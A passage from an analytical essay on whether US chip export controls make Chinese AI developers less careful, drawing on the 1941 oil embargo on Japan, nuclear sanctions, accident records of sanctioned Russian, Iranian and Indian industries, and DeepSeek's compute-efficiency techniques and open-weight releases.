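Record argues that Roosevelt meant to let Japan keep buying some oil, because he expected a complete cut-off to provoke it into invading the Dutch East Indies. But Japanese buyers now needed an export licence and a permit to spend their frozen dollars, and hardliners in the State and Treasury departments refused every application. When Roosevelt found out, he let the refusals stand. Lehmann (2009) disagrees and considers the embargo deliberate, the product of a policy that went back to the years after the First World War.

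Japan had enough oil to last 18 to 24 months of normal use, or less if it went to war. To get trade restored, it would have had to leave its alliance with Germany and withdraw from China and Indochina. The Japanese navy had about 70% of the American navy's tonnage in late 1941, and Japanese planners expected this to fall to 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944.

Japan's leaders knew that American industry was about ten times as large as theirs and that they would probably lose a long war. After months of debate, they chose to fight while their odds were best, hoping that heavy casualties would persuade the Americans to settle. The navy's chief of staff, Nagano, told a conference in September that it was better to go down fighting than to surrender. In the race models' terms, his enmity was close to 1. Officials in Washington had expected the disparity to make Japan cautious. Dean Acheson, one of the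 hardliners, thought no rational Japanese could expect an attack to end in anything but disaster.

Japan was in much the same position as the laggard that gambles in Stafford's model, since waiting meant falling further behind every month.

### Was Japan going to war anyway?

The embargo may not have caused the gamble, because Japan had been expanding by force for a decade. It seized Manchuria in 1931, invaded China in 1937 and allied itself with Germany in 1940. On 2 July 1941, more than three weeks before the asset freeze, a conference attended by the emperor adopted a policy of advancing south. The text, *Japanese Imperial Policy*, calls for preparing for war with Britain and the United States in case diplomacy fails, and declares that the possibility of such a war will not deter Japan. *The 5th Imperial Conference*, an account by JACAR, an official Japanese archive, reports that the same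 meeting settled the details of stationing troops in southern Indochina, the move that provoked the freeze.

Record largely accepts this objection. He considers Japanese aggression the root cause of the war and thinks that war was probably inevitable by the end of 1941. But the policy of 2 July accepted the risk of war with the United States without committing Japan to war. The embargo seems to have led Japan's leaders to set a deadline. On 6 September, with the oil cut off, they resolved to decide on war if diplomacy showed no prospect of success by early October, according to the *Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941 (Tentative Translation)*. The July policy also doesn't show what Japan would have done without any American pressure, because Japan had already been under partial embargoes for a year.

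The embargo probably had more influence on when Japan fought, and perhaps on whether it attacked the United States as well as the European colonies, than on what Japan wanted. This is a single case, famous because it ended in war, so it can't show how often denial leads to a gamble.

Chip controls are less likely than the embargo to provoke a similar gamble. Oil can be burned only once, but chips keep working for years after sales stop, so a Chinese developer would fall behind gradually, with no date by which it must act or give up. The American embargo, together with British and Dutch measures, also cut Japan's foreign trade by between half and three quarters, while chip controls restrict a single product, though an important one.

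In 1941, Japan went to war to seize the resource it had lost. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a Chinese move against Taiwan and its chip plants. Japan's case is therefore better evidence that a denied state may escalate than that its engineers will skip safety tests.

### Nuclear programmes that stopped or slowed

Nuclear weapons offer a closer parallel, because the United States and others have tried for decades to keep states from obtaining the parts and technology to build them. Hufbauer and colleagues think sanctions helped dissuade four countries, including two American allies, South Korea and Taiwan. In the mid-1970s American intelligence discovered that both allies were exploring nuclear weapons, and the threat of sanctions was enough. Pape counts Taiwan as a failure, however, because it went on reprocessing nuclear fuel after promising not to.

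The other two successes, Libya and Iraq, took much longer. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, after years of sanctions that also concerned terrorism and compensation for the bombing of an American airliner. In Iraq, sanctions after the 1991 war left Saddam Hussein short of money, and he spent what he had on police and palaces rather than on rebuilding his weapons programmes. But he kept pretending that he still had the weapons. American intelligence was fooled, and the United States invaded in 2003. A state that has given up its weapons programme may hide this, in which case its restraint doesn't reassure its rival.

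Sanctions did not stop the nuclear weapons programmes of India, Pakistan, North Korea or Iran, and all but Iran have tested a bomb. Hufbauer and colleagues nevertheless believe that denying these countries key components, such as centrifuges and triggering mechanisms, added years to each programme. This is their judgement, and they give no figure for the delay in any country. They also think that sanctions could no longer change a government's mind once its leaders had made getting a bomb an overriding goal.

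Drezner's theory fits reasonably well with the contrast between the two allies and the rivals, North Korea and Iran. How much the leaders wanted the weapon also matters. If Chinese leaders consider advanced AI as important as Pakistan's leaders considered the bomb, these cases suggest that the chip controls will slow China down but not persuade it to stop.

Slowing a programme does not necessarily make it more careful. In Gan's model, delay improves safety partly because safety research continues in the meantime. The nuclear cases record the delay but not how engineers used the extra time. Accident rates in industries under sanctions are more direct evidence of whether sanctions make engineers more or less careful.

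### Coercion and denial

Many of these cases combine coercion, in which the sender demands a change of behaviour and offers to lift the sanctions in return, with denial, in which the sender wants the target to have less of something. Pape calls the narrowest form of denial a strategic embargo, which withholds particular critical goods to prevent or delay improvements in the target's military capabilities. He excludes strategic embargoes from his count because they don't depend on anything the target does.

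The United States and its allies ran a similar embargo against the Soviet Union for nearly four decades, through a committee known as CoCom. Hufbauer and colleagues conclude that denying the Soviets components and technology hindered their progress on particular weapons systems, but that broad sanctions harmed the Soviet economy far less than its own mismanagement did.

Chip controls mostly serve to deny chips to China. The rules don't offer more chips to a Chinese developer that tests its models thoroughly or holds back a dangerous one, so they can affect how careful developers are only indirectly, by changing the price of compute or the gap and hostility between the two sides.

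The 4% and 56% success rates mostly measure whether targets met a demand, so they do not apply to the chip controls, which make none. Whether the controls slow China does not determine whether its developers become more or less careful. Drezner's prediction about concessions also does not apply directly, though it would if Washington offered chips in return for safety commitments. His account of how rivals think is still relevant, because a government that expects years of conflict is likely to see the controls as preparation for the next dispute and become more hostile.

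A state that expects coercion can avoid it by conceding early, but denial comes with no demand to concede to, so a state that expects it can only stockpile the goods or look for substitutes. Pape notes that modern states can usually reduce the damage through substitution.

Denial can still lead to restraint by discouraging the target. Pape observes that economic warfare, when it changes a target's behaviour at all, does so by persuading the target that it is too weak to achieve some goal. A competitor that is far behind stops racing for the same reason. Saddam Hussein's Iraq may be an example, but it was under near-total sanctions and had just lost a war. Chinese developers are only months behind, so they have much less reason to be discouraged.

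It is harder to say whether the lack of a demand makes a gamble more likely. Japan's leaders fought partly because they found the terms for ending the embargo humiliating. China faces no such ultimatum over chips, but it also can't end the controls by changing how it builds AI. Its only options are to make its own chips, get foreign ones by other means, or wait for American policy to change.

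## Accident records of industries cut off from foreign technology

The closest evidence on whether being cut off makes engineers more or less careful comes from industries that kept running dangerous machinery after losing foreign parts and expertise. Civil aviation has the best records, because investigators count crashes and regulators count flights. Nuclear accidents are too rare for good statistics, but India ran reactors for more than three decades with little access to foreign suppliers.

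### Three routes from denial to harm

Cutting an industry off from foreign technology can make it more dangerous in three ways. The industry may lack safety equipment, such as certified brakes. It may lack safety knowledge, such as a manufacturer's warning that a part tends to crack. Or its managers may accept more risk, for example by skipping an inspection to keep a route open. Only the third means that the industry has become less careful. An airline that never received the warning about the part could lose a plane even if it was as careful as before.

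When equipment is missing, a company often has to decide whether to operate without it. An airline without certified brakes can ground the plane, so if it knowingly flies with uncertified ones, it has chosen the risk. Grounded planes are therefore a sign of care, much as a withheld model would be for an AI developer. The sign is imperfect because even a reckless airline can't fly a plane without a working engine.

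### What Russian airlines lost in 2022

Russia had 801 passenger planes in late 2021, according to *West Sanctions Russian Aviation, But Moscow Decides to Keep Planes Flying* (Harris, 2023). Foreign models made up 70% of them and flew 95% of Russian airlines' flights. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Boeing, Airbus and the Western engine makers stopped supplying parts and technical support.

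Russia lost safety knowledge as well as parts. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Regulators’ Obligations for Compliance and Safety in an Era of Sanctions* (2023), manufacturers could no longer send Russian airlines service bulletins, help them with unusual repairs or answer their regulator's questions. Western regulators could not send them emergency airworthiness directives, which order operators to fix an unsafe condition immediately. This loss is probably smaller than it sounds, because American and European regulators publish their directives online. Detailed repair instructions belong to the manufacturers and are harder to get.

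The Russian government loosened its own rules within three months. From May 2022, airlines could use parts certified by the aviation authority of any country. They no longer needed the manufacturer's documents for a part, software updates for the plane's digital systems, or the latest navigation databases. Sanctions made some of these hard to obtain, but the government could have kept the requirements and left more planes idle. This is the clearest decision in the Russian record to accept more risk.

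A dispute over registration is weaker evidence. Western leasing companies owned most of the foreign planes and wanted them back, so Russia put the planes on its own register without proof that they had left the old one. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation body, declared this a significant safety concern in June 2022. ICAO's *Infractions of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2022) lists an Aeroflot flight from Cairo to Moscow on 3 March, a day after Bermuda had suspended the plane's airworthiness certificate. The danger was that from then on nobody with access to the manufacturer's advice would be checking the plane, which was presumably in no worse condition than before the suspension.

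Russian airlines still obtain parts for more than 700 jets, mostly Airbus and Boeing, by indirect routes, according to Reuters' *Russia asks UN aviation agency ICAO to ease sanctions over safety concerns* (2025). Harris mentions brokers in Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. In 2023 Russia also legalised stripping one plane to repair another. A part from a parked plane may be sound, but the Flight Safety Foundation warns that nobody can trace the history of parts that move around without proper paperwork.

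By June 2026, the shortage was keeping many planes on the ground. HNonline's *V Rusku je každé piate lietadlo uzemnené* (2026), citing the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that 130 of the 673 planes at the 11 airlines that carry over 90% of Russia's air passengers were idle. The Moscow Times' *Fleet Groundings Mount at Several Russian Airlines as Sanctions Strain Maintenance* (2026) adds that nearly 30% of planes were idle outside the state-controlled Aeroflot Group. At S7, the largest private airline, about 32% were idle, mostly because of engine problems. Airlines seem to have responded to the shortage at least partly by flying fewer planes, although we can't tell from the number of idle planes how well they maintained the rest.

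### Russian accidents and incidents

The Interstate Aviation Committee investigates accidents in Russia and several other post-Soviet states. Its counts for Russia, as reported by Harris and the Russian state news agency TASS, include private flying as well as airlines.

| Period | Fatal crashes in Russia | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18 | 70 |
| 2022 | 13 | 24 |
| First half of 2023 | 6 | 9 |
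| 2025 | 12 | 73 |

Fatal crashes have not increased under sanctions. A single crash caused 48 of the 73 deaths in 2025. The Interstate Aviation Committee's *IAC has prepared a Report on State of Aviation Safety for 2025* lists 14 fatal accidents across the whole region that year, down from 19 in 2024 and the fewest in 20 years.

These counts are only partly reassuring. Traffic fell by about 14% after the invasion, and most of the crashes involved small aircraft, which need fewer imported parts than airliners. The committee also answers to politicians. Harris notes that its report for 2019 is missing and that it declined to investigate the crash that killed Yevgeny Prigozhin, the mercenary chief who had led a mutiny two months earlier.

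Rates per flight are a better measure, but they are too noisy to reveal a moderate effect. For larger passenger aircraft in the region, the committee's rate of fatal crashes per million departures was 0.8 in 2018, 2.3 in 2019, 0 in 2020 and 1.9 in 2021, all before the sanctions. If these aircraft make a million departures a year and the true risk is the average of those four rates, 1.25, we would expect about five fatal crashes in four years. Even if sanctions raised the risk by half, the chance of seeing five or fewer would be roughly one in four. The record is therefore only weak evidence against a 50% increase in risk, though it is good evidence against a disaster.

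Russia reports 1.6 accidents per million departures for 2020 to 2024, compared with 2.0 for ICAO's member states. The Russian Federation's *ICAO Policies and Procedures for Assigning the Significant Safety Concern Status (SSC)* (2025) presented this rate to the UN body as a reason to withdraw the safety warning, but two of the five years came before the sanctions. The comparison also depends on the benchmark. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counts accidents differently and gives a world average of 1.27 for 2021 to 2025. In another paper for the same assembly, *Incompatibility of Unilateral Coercive Measures with the Provisions of the Convention* (2025), Russia argued that sanctions compromise flight safety. Russia had a reason to make each claim, so each is weak evidence on its own.

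*Is Flying in Russia as Deadly as it Seems?* (Benson, 2025) examines Russian aviation using data from JACDEC, a German company that tracks airline safety. Total losses of aircraft stayed about level and serious incidents rose slightly, but technical problems such as engine failures clearly became more frequent after 2022. JACDEC's chief executive thought a lack of certified parts could explain this, but not that the shortage was severe enough to make planes crash. He also attributed part of the increase to more open reporting. Another safety specialist claimed that airline staff hide incidents, which would make the count too low.

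A press count shows a much steeper rise. The Moscow Times' *Incidents Involving Russian Airliners Quadruple in 2025* (2025) reports that the exiled news outlet Novaya Gazeta Europe found more than 800 equipment malfunctions between January and late November 2025, compared with just over 200 a year earlier. The outlet relied on a channel that monitors incidents, and the channel's coverage may have changed. The count also includes malfunctions that led airlines to cancel a flight, as a careful airline should.

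### Parts, age and pilots

Individual accidents are hard to attribute to a single cause. In September 2023 a Ural Airlines Airbus made an emergency landing, apparently after its hydraulics failed, and some people blamed sanctions. But a Russian aviation journalist cited by Harris concluded that the pilots played a bigger role, because they headed for an airport they didn't have enough fuel to reach. Their decision was an ordinary piloting error, even if missing parts caused the fault.

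The crash that killed 48 people in July 2025 involved an Antonov An-24, a Soviet plane built in 1976. Investigators thought crew error was the most likely cause. One aviation consultant told Benson that a plane of that age would probably have left service without the sanctions. If so, the sanctions contributed by keeping an old plane in use, even though it was not Western. But he said many remote Siberian airports cannot handle newer or larger jets, so the plane might have stayed in service anyway.

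After the crash, the authorities grounded the airline and ordered inspections of 51 regional carriers. The head of Russia's aviation agency said that events in 2025 led several companies to lose their operating certificates or have them suspended (Interstate Aviation Committee, *The IAC Chairman took part in the meeting of the Public Council*). In August 2026 the transport ministry was planning more triggers for unscheduled checks, including damage to planes on the ground (Абдуллина, 2026, *Риски берут под крыло*). Airlines blamed that damage partly on airports' deteriorating equipment and skills, while the airports linked it to more frequent repair work.

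The same government relaxed safety rules in 2022 and tightened enforcement from 2025, with sanctions in place throughout. Harris suggested to Benson that the inspections might also help the state take over smaller airlines. Even so, sanctions clearly did not always push the regulator in the same direction. Keeping the rules in 2022 would have meant grounding much of the fleet, whereas closing one small airline in 2025 did the country little harm.

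### Iran's ageing fleet

The United States has restricted sales of aircraft and parts to Iran for most of the time since the 1979 revolution, long enough for the fleet to grow old. USA Today (2018) gave the average age of Iranian airliners as 20.8 years, compared with about 11 at major American airlines. An official quoted by the Financial Tribune, an Iranian newspaper, put it at 27 years, compared with 5 in the United Arab Emirates and 6.5 in Turkey. The same official said that only 80 of 150 registered planes were airworthy. The shortage in Russia has so far grounded a far smaller share of its fleet.

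Observers disagree about how sanctions have affected the safety of Iranian airlines. According to USA Today, decades of sanctions deprived Iran of equipment and expertise and contributed to an unusually high passenger death rate. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, found no grave deterioration in the airlines' safety record due to sanctions, despite an average fleet age of 23 years. Both could be right, because a death rate can be high without having risen. Checking whether it rose would require a comparable rate from before the sanctions, but that means going back to the 1970s, when flying was much more dangerous everywhere.

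There is some testimony that Iranian airlines cut corners, though not mainly because of sanctions. The official in the Financial Tribune complained that government price controls had left private airlines to choose between shrinking and compromising on safety. A poor airline has the same temptation with or without sanctions. *Reducing airline accident risk and saving lives* examined 372 airlines in 70 countries from 1990 to 2016 and found that profitable airlines had fewer accidents, as did those with more qualified directors and stable leadership.

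Money is therefore both a confounder and a way for sanctions to do harm. If sanctions make an airline less profitable, its safety may suffer even when it can still buy every part it needs. A study that only compared sanctioned airlines with others would mix this effect with the effects of bad management, price controls and old planes. *A novel sequential risk assessment model for analyzing commercial aviation accidents* (Nosrati Malekjahan, Husseinzadeh Kashan and Sajadi, 2024) criticises earlier accident research for usually ignoring how such risks interact, which is a particular problem when studying sanctions.

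Both sides of the debate over Iran's aviation safety have obvious political interests. After a helicopter crash killed Iran's president in May 2024, the Washington Institute blamed the country's poor aviation safety on the regime's mismanagement and corruption rather than on sanctions. Iranian officials have argued that they kept standards up despite sanctions. In Tasnim's *Iran among Top 10 Countries in Observing Flight Safety Standards*, the head of the civil aviation agency said that Iran beat the world average on seven of eight measures in an ICAO inspection. He gave numbers for only one measure, on which Iran's rate of deficiencies was 14.29% and the average was 15.08%. Such inspections assess laws and oversight, so a country can do well in them and still have many crashes.

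Iran is good evidence that cutting a country off from foreign technology for years leaves it with old and idle planes, but weak evidence about whether it makes managers more reckless.

### India's reactors after 1974

India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. Canada formally ended nuclear cooperation two years later. The United States and other exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which until 2008 barred sales of nuclear technology to countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as The India Forum (2019) explains. India's isolation was partly its own choice, because successive governments refused international safeguards on the reactors it built itself. (Safeguards in this sense are checks that nobody diverts material to weapons, and have little to do with preventing accidents.)

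Many of India's power reactors followed a Canadian design called CANDU, so the break with Canada meant India lost the advice of the designers and of other operators who had seen the same faults. According to CCNR, a Canadian campaign group, Canada quietly resumed cooperation from 1989 through the CANDU Owners Group, an alliance of the reactor's maker and the utilities that run it. India could then learn from other operators' experience for almost 20 years while the trade ban still prevented it from buying reactors.

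One argument for such help is that India would otherwise run its reactors unsafely. Martin, a critic of the Canadian cooperation, thought India would probably have had to shut them down instead. If he was right, withholding the knowledge would have reduced the danger, just as grounding planes does. But India had already run Canadian-designed reactors for 13 years without official Canadian help, so a complete shutdown seems unlikely.

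India's best-known reactor accident happened after that channel had opened. In March 1993, turbine blades broke at the Narora power station, hydrogen and oil caught fire, and the reactor lost electrical power for about 17 hours. No radiation escaped. General Electric had warned the Indian turbine manufacturer about the blade design in 1989, but the operator did not replace the blades until after the fire. Safety knowledge had therefore reached India despite the trade ban. The failure to act on it seems closer to accepting more risk than to lacking knowledge, though it could also have been slowness.

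India has never had a reactor accident on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima. Mishra (2022) cites more than 260 reactor-years of experience (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), alongside fires and other incidents. He also notes that the three most severe accidents happened in some of the most advanced nuclear countries. Worldwide, there has been roughly one such accident for every 5,000 reactor-years. Even if India's reactors had been ten times as dangerous as the average, they would have had about a 60% chance of running for 260 reactor-years without one, so the absence of such an accident is weak evidence of how safe they are.

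The reopening of trade in 2008 does not provide a clear before-and-after test of safety either, because safety reviews after the Fukushima accident in 2011 changed practice around the world during the same period. A reactor at Kakrapar also had a serious coolant leak in 2016, when India could already buy foreign technology. The most visible effect of the reopening was on output. India had been short of uranium, and its reactors ran at about half their capacity in 2008 and 2009. With imported fuel, they reached about 80% within a few years.

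Weak regulation is another possible explanation for India's accidents. The Express Tribune's *The alarming safety record of India’s nuclear power plants*, an opinion article in a Pakistani newspaper, argues that India's nuclear regulator lacks technical staff and answers to the department whose plants it oversees. The newspaper is hardly neutral about India, but the problem it describes would exist with or without a trade ban.

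The fuel shortage is the part of India's experience that most resembles a chip shortage. Uranium, like compute, determines how much a system can do more than how safe it is. India responded by running its reactors at lower power, which caused fairly little disruption because nuclear power supplied so little of its electricity, only about 2% even in 2023, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in India*.

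### How far this applies to AI

Aircraft need particular imported parts to be safe, but AI models mostly don't. A developer can test a model on the same chips it uses for training, and many tests will run on older or domestic chips. A chip shortage can limit safety work, but it doesn't deprive a developer of an essential safety device. Missing equipment is therefore a much weaker reason to expect accidents in AI than in aviation.

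A lack of safety knowledge is also less of a problem for AI, because researchers publish most safety methods and the chip controls do not stop anyone in China from reading them. Companies do keep some details private, such as how they test whether a model can help someone make biological weapons. The CANDU Owners Group is a precedent for sharing such details, since it shows that countries can share safety experience without lifting a ban on hardware.

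The accident records provide the weakest evidence on the remaining factor, the decision to accept more risk. Russia's rule changes in 2022 are a clear example of such a decision. The airlines' own conduct is more mixed, since many planes were grounded but there are some reports of poor practice. Price controls are blamed in the Iranian testimony, and the failure to replace the blades at Narora may have had nothing to do with isolation.

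Two differences suggest that AI developers could be less careful than these industries. First, an airline crash kills the airline's own customers and crew, and everyone finds out the same day. A developer that publishes the weights of a poorly tested model may never learn who misused it, and the harm may fall on strangers in another country. Second, airlines and power stations gained nothing by being first, and none stood to lose everything if a foreign rival finished earlier. They were under pressure to save money and parts, but only to keep running. The accident records are therefore evidence of how scarcity affects care, but not of whether those behind in a race take more risks, as the race models predict.

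Scarcity by itself seems to have reduced output more visibly than it reduced safety. Russian and Iranian airlines left planes idle, Indian reactors ran at half power, and DeepSeek limited access to its paid service when it was short of chips. Each could use less of what was scarce without necessarily taking more risk. An AI company can respond the same way to a chip shortage that mainly limits how many users it can serve, but not to one that delays its next model in a race with competitors.

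The Russian case also suggests tracking rules as well as accidents. Moscow dropped requirements within three months, while four years of crash data are still not enough to tell whether airliners became moderately more dangerous. If a chip shortage led Beijing to weaken or postpone a testing requirement for AI models, that change would probably be visible long before any rise in accidents.

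## Efficiency gains under chip limits and what they cost in safety

Airlines and power stations that lost foreign technology mostly responded by running less machinery. An AI developer can also try to get more out of each chip, and Chinese developers have done a lot of this since 2022. That can free up compute for safety testing, but other ways of making up for missing chips, such as copying from a stronger model, may be dangerous.

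### Scarcity and the direction of invention

The economist John Hicks suggested in the 1930s that when an input becomes expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. This is hard to test because inventions also change prices. In *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention*, Hanlon (2015) avoided this problem by studying a shock from outside the industry. The American Civil War cut the supply of cotton from the Southern states, so British mills had to switch to lower-quality Indian cotton. Hanlon found that the switch led to new technologies that made Indian cotton more productive. As these became available, its relative price recovered, even though it had become the more plentiful kind.

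This shows that scarcity can change what people invent, but not that the British cotton industry ended up better off than it would have been without the war. People who say the chip controls backfired are making roughly that stronger claim about China. Cotton spinners also had a substitute they could improve. The nearest equivalents for Chinese AI developers are domestic chips from Huawei and the weakened chips that Nvidia could still sell them.

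Studies of Chinese patents have mixed results. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares patent applications before and after US technology restrictions, in affected fields and across patent offices. Chinese applications fell by up to 40% in the United States and up to 20% at the European and international offices. The study suggests that a shrinking American market gave Chinese companies less reason to innovate. But a company that no longer expects to sell abroad also has less reason to apply for patents there, so the drop may be a poor measure of how much it invents.

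*The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) instead traces the scientific ideas behind 6.7 million patents filed in China to the countries whose researchers published them. It finds that Chinese inventors increasingly rely on Chinese science. That would make it harder to slow China down by withholding American research, but the study does not cover withholding hardware. Neither study looks at AI laboratories in particular. The laboratories' own technical reports are more informative.

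### What DeepSeek did with 2,048 chips

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. The company's paper *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that, to comply with export rules, the H800's links to other chips in the same machine run at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. Chips constantly exchange results when training a large model, so slow links leave them idle.

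According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the main techniques were these:

- Using a small part of the model at a time. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it consists largely of separate "experts", and only about 37 billion parameters are active for any one token (a word or piece of a word). This design, called a mixture of experts, gives a model the capacity to store a lot of knowledge without the cost of using all of it at every step.
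- Compressing the working memory. A model stores intermediate results for all the text it has read so far, and these can fill a chip's memory. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), which examines how to run DeepSeek's models on Huawei hardware, reports that DeepSeek's method shrinks this store by up to 93.3%.
- Rounding numbers more coarsely. DeepSeek did most of the heavy arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. It kept sensitive steps at higher precision, and in trials on smaller models the training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result.
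- Hiding the communication. Passing data between machines would have taken about as long as the calculations themselves. DeepSeek wrote a schedule, DualPipe, that does both at once. It also sent each token to at most four machines, which reduced traffic on the slowest links.
- Learning more from each text. The model practised predicting further ahead than the next token, which improved its results.

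DeepSeek also used one of its own R1 models, which reason at length before answering, as a teacher for V3, a form of in-house distillation.

### What the $5.6 million covers

V3 became famous for a training cost of $5.6 million. DeepSeek calculated that figure by multiplying the hours its chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
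| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The figure covers only the final training run. DeepSeek states that the figure excludes earlier research and the trial runs that tested designs, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the cost of serving users. It is therefore not comparable to an American company's whole AI budget, although people often compare the two.

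DeepSeek's reported figure of 2.8 million chip-hours for V3 is believable for what it covers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts about 2.5 million for a model like V3, using standard formulas that relate a model's size and training data to the compute it needs. V3 was efficient, but it still followed these formulas.

### Chinese models in late 2026

DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time. That is about 3%, compared with 5.5% in V3. The savings are largest on very long texts. At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computing per token and 10% of the working memory that the previous model, V3.2, needed. The smaller V4-Flash needs 10% of the computing and 7% of the memory. DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro is about three to six months behind the best American models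 in reasoning.

Other developers are making similar efforts. On 23 November Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters.

Better engineering has not removed the shortage. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.AI had planned to release a much larger model, GLM-5.5, in November but has fallen behind schedule. Unnamed sources told the newspaper that the new American rule on rented computing power could delay the release into 2027. They also said Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access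 to Chips* describes the outlook for Chinese developers as dire.

### Did the controls make Chinese developers efficient?

Critics of the chip controls often argue that they led Chinese developers to use compute more efficiently. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a January 2025 Brookings article for the claim that the controls may be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to make better use of limited compute. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) point to Tencent, which used H20 chips to power its Hunyuan-Large model. They think efficiency gains have eroded the advantage that the controls gave the United States.

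The H800 differs from the H100 mainly in its slower links between chips, so the export controls very probably explain the work DeepSeek put into those links. DeepSeek's engineers say they avoided a common way of splitting calculations between chips during training because it works badly with limited bandwidth, and they present DualPipe as part of the same response.

The other techniques are harder to credit to the controls. Developers with unlimited access to chips also want to use fewer of them, since chips cost money. Mixture-of-experts models existed before October 2022, and American companies routinely distil their large models into cheaper ones. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year. Barnett also traced 17 of the innovations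 in DeepSeek-V3 to the papers that introduced them and found that DeepSeek had developed only five, so most of the model's efficiency seems to come from ideas developed elsewhere.

I think that the controls steered and perhaps hastened some of the work, but that most of it would have happened anyway.

Efficiency gains also close less of the gap than people often assume, because the leader can use the same methods. DeepSeek publishes its techniques in detail. If two countries both adopt a technique that triples what a chip can do, the one with seven times as many chips still has seven times as much effective compute. Workarounds for slow links between chips are an exception, since they help developers with fast links less. American laboratories also keep many of their methods private, so the exchange of ideas probably favours them. The more important effect for safety may be that efficiency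 gains let more developers everywhere afford a given dangerous capability.

### How much compute new methods need

A shortage could still slow China down if inventing efficient methods itself took a lot of compute. Barnett listed 36 innovations used in DeepSeek-V3 and in Llama 3, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, and estimated the compute behind the experiments in each original paper. A researcher limited to eight H100s could have developed about half of them. A quarter needed almost no total compute because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though some of these needed many chips at once for a short test.

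Barnett concludes that chip controls are unlikely to slow this kind of progress, although the computing it requires is rising. Among innovations that needed substantial computing, the amount grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. By 2028 the median experiment might use the equivalent of 1,000 H100s, which would still be less than 0.1% of the computing power China had at the end of 2025.

These numbers understate how much compute research takes. They leave out failed experiments, which may use more compute than the successful ones, and later tests of whether a method still helps in a much larger model. They also cover only pre-training, while developers now put a growing amount of compute into the stages after it. A laboratory with few chips can have a good idea but struggle to find out whether it works at full size.

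### Whether a shortage squeezes testing

DeepSeek-V3's accounts suggest that if its safety training was thin, a chip shortage was not the main reason. Post-training, the stage in which developers normally teach a model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, took 5,000 of V3's 2,788,000 chip-hours, or about 0.2%. Spending ten times as long on it would have cost DeepSeek another $90,000, adding 1.6% to the total.

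That may be less true now. DeepSeek trained separate versions of V4 for mathematics, coding and other fields, using reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and then merged them into one model. This post-training probably takes a much larger share of total compute than V3's did, so extra safety training would compete for compute with training the company values more. How much compute DeepSeek used to test either model for dangerous abilities is unknown.

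Developers seem to feel the shortage most when they serve users. Lim (2026), in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*, describes reports from November that DeepSeek had begun to cut off long conversations and cap daily use for people who don't pay. A safety filter that checks every request and answer uses the same scarce capacity. If it added 5% to the computing needed for each answer, a company whose chips were already fully occupied would have to turn away about one request in 20. That could tempt a company to drop the filter, but this is conjecture, since no public evidence shows a Chinese company doing so for this reason.

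Developers rarely speak on the record about how chip limits affect them. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that chip bans were the company's real problem, and the more recent accounts come from users and unnamed sources. These accounts attribute late releases and rationed service to the shortage, but they don't show whether any developer shortened a safety test.

A late release might help safety, as delay does in Gan's model. If Moonshot has to wait a year between major models instead of six months, its staff will have twice as long to study each one, though they may not use the time for safety work.

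### Cheaper methods and the price of safety work

The techniques that let developers do more with few chips also make safety work cheaper. For example, testers might run an AI agent on a long task to see whether it deceives its operators. For runs near a million tokens, a budget that covers 100 runs on V3.2 would cover roughly 370 on V4-Pro. The saving is smaller for short exchanges, which make up many standard safety tests.

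The same techniques also reduce the compute needed for capability work. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, a method that doubles what every chip can do has the same effect as halving the price of compute, and this can make a disaster either more or less likely. Developers may also use the saved compute for longer reasoning. DeepSeek presents V4's efficiency as a way for models to reason for longer and take on longer tasks, and tests of such a model have to become longer as well.

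An efficiency gain would clearly help safety if it applied more to safety work than to capability work. Some gains might, such as using a model that needs little compute to check the answers of one that needs much more. But I know of no evidence that Chinese developers have put their savings into safety, or that the chip controls led them to find such methods.

### Publishing weights when chips are short

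A developer with too few chips to serve everyone can publish its model's weights and let other companies run the model on their own chips. The developer gains users and influence without buying hardware, but it can no longer withdraw the model or watch for misuse. Chip controls could therefore increase the total risk if they push developers towards open weights, even if the developers' own testing stays the same.

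*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) links American restrictions to China's compute-efficient models and the growth of its open ecosystem. The timing is consistent with this link, since Chinese companies published many strong models while the controls were in force. DeepSeek released the weights of both V3 and V4 and has had to ration its service.

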